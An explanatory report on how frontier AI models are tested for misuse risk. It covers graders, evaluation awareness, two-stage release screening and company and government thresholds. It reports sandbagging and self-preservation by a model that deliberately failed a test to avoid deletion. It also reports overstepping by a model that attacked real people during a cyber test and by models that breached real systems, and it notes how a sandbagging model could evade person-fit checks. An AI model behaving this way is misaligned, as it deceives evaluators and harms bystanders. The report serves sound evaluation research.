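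### When answers outrun the grader

Lin's cheap graders were reliable when they had a correct answer to compare against, and this seems to hold even when the tested model is stronger than the grader. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade several newer models, then had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong. It judged only 3% of them possibly correct. The review didn't cover answers marked correct, so it couldn't detect wrong answers that the grader had passed, but there is little reason to expect many of these for short questions with definite answers.

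Mistakes in the answer key limit the score a model can honestly earn. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, after an audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined, according to R&D World. Akhtar and colleagues note that many of the problems models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. If 10% of the problems in a set reject correct answers, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that scores 95% must have matched some of the faulty tests, perhaps because it had seen them in training. Evaluators should therefore audit the remaining failures before concluding that models have stopped improving.

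Free-form plans are harder to grade because stronger models write more of the fluent but flawed plans that autograders tend to pass. Experts can correct the scores as long as they notice the flaws. At some point they will start to miss them, and comparing the experts' grades may not reveal this because they may all miss the same mistake.

Evaluators can measure how close they are to that point by planting errors. Someone adds a fault to a number of sound plans, and experts review them along with the rest. The results give a rough correction:

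true share of flawed plans ≈ share in which experts find a flaw / share of planted flaws that they find

If experts find flaws in 20% of a new model's plans but notice only half of the flaws planted to test them, about 40% of the plans are probably flawed. Even that estimate is likely too low, because people can only plant mistakes they can think of.

Beyond that point, the best way to grade a model's answers is to compare them with physical results. OpenAI's tests that ask a model to predict how proteins and viruses behave already do this, using laboratory data, so nobody has to judge the model's reasoning. Checking a whole plan in a laboratory takes much longer, so evaluators would have to pick a few steps whose outcomes they can measure safely.

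The limit matters less when the danger threshold is low. If a developer adds safeguards once a model can write a plan as good as a competent graduate's, graders only need to recognise plans of that quality, and how much better the model is doesn't affect the decision. The limit matters most when the threat is expert attackers who want to create something new, because the evaluator then has to judge ideas that no expert has tried.

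### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if a model recognises it, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability, is a greater threat to a misuse metric than evaluation awareness alone because it makes a dangerous model look safe. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

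In a test reported in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, whereas most misuse tests examine what it can do. Evaluators can't safely assume that the model is unaware of being tested, but the figure doesn't show that it changed its behaviour or deliberately scored lower. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If it did so 90% of the time, it could hardly tell tests from real work.

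Misuse evaluators should probably assume that awareness is close to 100%, since a model that gets 300 virology questions in a row can tell it is being tested without subtle clues. Evaluators need to know how awareness affects the score, but developers publish little about this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness from invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. Anthropic found that awareness seemed to influence a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for earlier models. cheema complains that the company gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

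It isn't obvious whether a test overstates or understates misuse potential when the model thinks the situation is simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model that thinks nothing is real may try harder than it would for an actual criminal, and the test would then overstate how much help the criminal would get.

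Reading a model's answers is not enough to detect evaluation awareness. In AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, as IAPS reports them, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%).

Cheap repeated tests are especially easy for models to recognize, because they use the same format thousands of times and their questions may end up in training data. But repetition also makes some underperformance easier to detect. Suppose a model's estimated ability gives it a 95% chance of solving an easy task and a 20% chance of solving a hard one. It then has a 76% chance of solving only the easy task and a 1% chance of solving only the hard one. Both results give a score of one out of two, but the second is a reason to suspect underperformance.

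Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a check of this kind, person-fit, by telling models that they were being evaluated and should therefore be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. The check wrongly flagged 10% of normal models. It caught at least 90% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour on only some questions, but only 35% of runs in which it changed on all of them, because a model that is cautious on every question looks like a different but normal model. Comparing each model with its own earlier results caught most of the rest, and together the two checks caught 94–97%.

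The second check isn't available for a new model, because it has no earlier results. A developer could compare it with versions saved during training, but an outside evaluator usually can't. The experiment also used models instructed to be cautious on a refusal benchmark. A model trying to hide an ability could fail the hard tasks and pass the easy ones, and would then look like an honest but weaker model.

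Another check is to give the model the same task twice, presented once as a test and once as ordinary work. A large difference in scores is a warning that test results may not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use. A small difference is reassuring only if the model did not recognize the second version as a test, and strong models are increasingly good at recognizing tests.

### Best performance and reliable performance

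A model that solves a task once may not solve it every time. Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, measures this difference with 544 questions meant to be easy for people, arranged in 136 groups of four similar questions. For each group, Kelly and colleagues estimate the chance that a model gets at least one answer right in 16 attempts, four on each question, and the chance that it gets all 16 right.

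| Model | Single attempt | At least 1 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

If every attempt were independent, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would get all 16 attempts right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does better because its failures are concentrated on a few questions. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the set does not represent everyday tasks. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how reliable these models would be at planning an attack.

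The distinction between a model's best performance and its reliable performance is still useful for misuse tests, because attackers differ in what they need. Someone breaking into a network usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked and can try again, so the model's best performance matters. A novice in a laboratory may follow a wrong instruction for weeks before noticing, and needs the model to be right nearly every time. Reliable performance is therefore probably a better guide to how much a novice would gain. To rule out a dangerous capability, however, evaluators should use the best performance, since an attacker may find a way to check the answers.

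Refusals complicate the comparison because Kelly and colleagues count them as failures. This lowers Claude Opus 5.5's score for all 16 attempts from 67.4% to 63.0%, even though the questions are harmless. In a misuse test with safeguards on, refusals could cause most of the failures, so evaluators should report refusals separately.

Measuring reliability can also keep a saturated test informative without new tasks. All 18 models in the study score at least 98.5% when one success is enough, but they range from 18.6% to 92.4% when every attempt has to succeed. This only requires running the test several times. However, the wider range reflects how consistently models do what they can already do, so it doesn't reveal new abilities. The best model already scores 92.4%, so this measure doesn't have much room for higher scores either.

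## Combining cheap tests and expert review in a release decision

A developer that can't give every model version a full expert review can run automated tests on all of them and review only those that score above a warning level. The developer sets this level low enough that a dangerous version should rarely score below it. Versions below the level go ahead without the review, which may include expert grading, attempts by specialists to misuse the model, or a human trial.

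Here is an invented example. A developer produces 20 versions a year, of which 2 are truly over the danger threshold. The screen has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the dangerous versions, and 70% specificity, meaning that it clears 70% of the harmless ones. In an average year,

versions sent to review = 2 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.3 = 7.2

dangerous versions missed = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, or one every five years

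If a review takes 50 expert hours, roughly the time it takes to label 100 long plans, the developer needs 360 expert hours a year instead of 1,000.

One miss every five years is optimistic, because it assumes reviewers never make mistakes. If they also miss 10% of the dangerous versions they see, the two stages together catch 81%, and a dangerous version gets through about every 2.6 years. The misses would probably also cluster. Most versions in a given year descend from the same model, so a flaw in the test that hides an ability in one version is likely to hide it in the next few.

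Developers also can't easily measure their screen's sensitivity. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of dangerous versions, a developer would have to see it flag 29 in a row. At two dangerous versions a year, that would take over 14 years.

### How a biased grader changes the screen

The autograders tested against experts often scored too high or too low. To see how these errors affect the screen, suppose that scores within each group of versions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the developer set the warning level using accurate grades.

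| | Accurate grader | Danger scores 10 points too low | Danger scores 10 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 61% | 99% |
| Specificity | 70% | 94% | 32% |
| Versions sent to review each year | 7.2 | 2.4 | 14.3 |
| Dangerous versions missed | One every 5 years | One every 15 months | One every 44 years |

If a grader scores too high, it wastes the experts' time, so someone will soon complain. A grader that scores too low is harder to notice because the drop in reviews and false alarms looks like an improvement. Reviewing a few cleared versions at random wouldn't expose the problem quickly. Only about 4% of them would be dangerous, so two such reviews a year would give the developer about a 9% chance of finding one. Checking the grader on individual answers would expose the problem much faster, because each version produces hundreds of them.

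If the error is the same for every model, the developer can correct for it by moving the warning level by 10 points, but an error that varies between models is harder to correct.

### What a rule-out requires

In the example, 10% of all versions are dangerous. The share is 1.6% among versions that score below the warning level and 25% among those that score above it. A low score is therefore good evidence of safety, but three out of four flagged versions are harmless.

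This is partly because the warning level is low and partly because most of the tests measure something that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack.

A low score supports ruling out a risk only if attackers cannot work around the tested skill and the evaluators brought out the model's full ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, testers may also need to fine-tune it, since attackers could do the same. If the model may be sandbagging, OpenAI plans to find a way to overcome this or use a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

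OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model. To rule out a danger, a model's score must therefore fall below the dangerous level by some margin. For example, later tools could raise a model's success rate by almost 40%, the gain AISI found on programming tasks. If the model would be dangerous at a 60% success rate, only a score below about 43% rules out the danger.

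The number of attempts matters too. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, evaluators would need 59 failures in a row.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the elements of companies' policies. But METR describes it as an intention, and outsiders can rarely check how hard a company tried to draw out a model's capabilities.

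### OpenAI's two stages

OpenAI adopted a two-stage evaluation design in April 2025, partly because it was releasing models more often. Its "scalable evaluations" are automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" that OpenAI chooses in advance. Its "deep dives" include expert attempts at misuse, tests by outside organisations and laboratory studies. OpenAI also uses the deep dives to check periodically that the automated tests still work.

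The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may clear it without a deep dive. If it scores above them, the group weighs all the evidence, including the quality of the test, and can order a deep dive before it decides. The group then sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, who make the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

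The framework covers a minor update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability, so somebody has to suspect such an increase before the full set of tests becomes mandatory. It would be safer to run cheap tests on every version.

OpenAI also wants its evaluations to have high recall (sensitivity) and high precision, the share of flagged versions that are truly dangerous. In the example, precision is only 25%. For both to reach 90%, the screen could wrongly flag only about 1% of harmless versions, and there is no public evidence that any misuse test is that accurate. Since experts review the flagged versions anyway, it makes sense to accept low precision in a first-stage test.

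OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how the two stages work in practice. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two thresholds for cyber capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company acted before it had a final finding. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls and monitored all uses of the model as an agent.

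OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then built the newer version of ExploitBench because it worried that the public version's flaws had appeared in Astra's training data. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. The Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but the expert evidence described publicly covers one browser and one operating system, so someone had to judge that the result would generalise.

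### The 2026 rewrite

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any of its models reached a Critical level. But it announced the rewrite on 18 August, after it had failed to rule out that level for Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new framework will combine monitoring, alignment work and security across training and deployment. The announced changes mostly concern how OpenAI contains a model during development and don't alter how it interprets test scores. The September decision on Astra still used the 2025 definition of Critical.

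The change of emphasis makes sense after the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had in effect ruled out a real danger before it had a release decision to make.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described structured, evidence-based arguments about risk as a goal, and the company was still working on a framework for them. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* required one review before staff could use a research model and another before release. Screening therefore happens earlier, and a risk it misses can still cause harm inside the company.

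### When automated tests no longer rule a danger out

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its tests included laboratory questions, written plans, expert attempts at misuse and a human trial. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released the model with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require them, although it had not shown that the model gave that much help.

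By 2026 Anthropic was releasing the same model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block some biology and cyber tasks, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has a different level of safeguards. Access to the later Mythos 5.2 is limited to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A borderline test result therefore matters less, because the company can release a capability to only some users.

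Anthropic already treats recent models as having reached its lower biology threshold, which concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons, but it still has to judge whether models reach the higher one, which concerns novel weapons. In November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

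A warning level set below the danger threshold gives developers notice only when progress is gradual. If the warning level is a quarter of the danger threshold, measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, developers get 7.2 months of notice. They get none if a single new model quadruples the length. A similar jump occurred on AISI's hardest cyber range, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved and GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run. A hard enough test would still detect such a jump before release, but too late for safeguards that the developer needed during training.

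Google DeepMind (2025) runs "early-warning evaluations" and applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of its danger thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. It then makes a broader assessment, in which it explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added a further set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

Once a developer stops trying to rule out the capability, the release decision depends mostly on whether the safeguards work, which automated tests can help measure. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try again. If ten attempts on Astra were independent, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also screens conversations with classifiers and watches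 for suspicious accounts.

### Differences between companies' thresholds

A developer can only rule out what its threshold describes, and the companies' thresholds differ. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording for cyber risks as it stood in early 2026:

| Company and level | What the model would have to do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Capability |
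| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift and harm |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – |

Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. A cyber range can provide much of the evidence for OpenAI's thresholds. Google DeepMind's also requires an estimate of how much attackers would gain and how much damage they would do, which has all the uncertainty of expected-harm models. Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its policy in February 2026 but still restricts cyber tasks. Without a threshold, outsiders can't tell what result would make the company add or remove precautions.

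Unlike its cyber thresholds, OpenAI's biology threshold is relative to a baseline. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date prevents several small gains from going uncounted, as they could if each new model became the baseline for the next. But the threshold is hard to test now, because a control group in 2026 would have to work without any tool released in the previous five years, and the participants couldn't forget what they had learned from those tools.

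The companies also define a serious outcome differently from the law. OpenAI's framework covers events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anterola and colleagues note that the laws in California and New York cover risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under these laws without reaching the severity that OpenAI's framework covers.

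### What governments ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories agree to elicit at least as much capability from a model as realistic attackers could, and to leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. These commitments are close to the conditions for soundly ruling out a risk.

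The Code has also widened the range of risks that companies assess. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it didn't meet the definition of severe harm. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, has risk levels for harmful manipulation. OpenAI could therefore have to assess a model's ability to manipulate people under the second framework but not the first.

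The US standards agency NIST has guidelines on managing misuse risk that focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools an attacker already has. CSIS recommends the same approach and wants evaluators to state which attacker they are considering, which barrier the model weakens and what obstacles remain. An automated benchmark can't measure marginal risk by itself, because it tests only the model.

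US federal agencies also had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026). Classified tests could use dangerous material that nobody can publish, which would reduce the need for harmless stand-ins, but outside researchers couldn't check the grading.

### Precaution or direct evidence

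When a model passes every automated test, a developer can add safeguards immediately or wait for direct evidence of uplift. One reason to wait is that high scores have often overstated how much models help in practice. Safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI's new monitoring during development adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, and the company expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security. If every new model triggers the same precautions, the test no longer affects the decision.

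The developer can no longer rely on an exhausted test for reassurance, but the test also isn't evidence of danger in itself. In the example, if the screen flags all 20 versions, the chance that any given version is dangerous stays at 10%, the same as before the test.

The case for precaution is that direct evidence may come too late or never. The biology trial took more than a year from design to results, and it would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Nobody can ethically test whether a novice could complete a real biological attack, so a developer that insists on proof can always point to some step that nobody has demonstrated. Gathering evidence can also be risky. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during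 evaluations.

A rough calculation shows where each position is stronger. Adding safeguards is worthwhile if

q × e × H > C

where q is the chance that the model is dangerous, e is the share of harm the safeguards would prevent, H is the harm a dangerous model would do without them, and C is their cost. With q at 10% and safeguards that prevent half the harm, the harm has to be more than 20 times the cost. For a possible epidemic, a classifier that blocks a narrow set of virology requests easily meets that condition. Withholding a whole model from everyone costs far more, so it needs better evidence.

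The time needed to get direct evidence also matters. In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from a warning to a finding in 25 days, so a developer can reasonably keep a model restricted while experts test it and then decide based on the results. In biology, the same policy would delay a release by a year or more, and by then newer models would have replaced the one being tested. It is better to release such a model with biology safeguards, state in advance what trial result would justify relaxing them, and then run the trial. The developer should require the upper end of the trial's estimate to be below the level of uplift it considers dangerous, rather than accept the mere lack of a significant effect.
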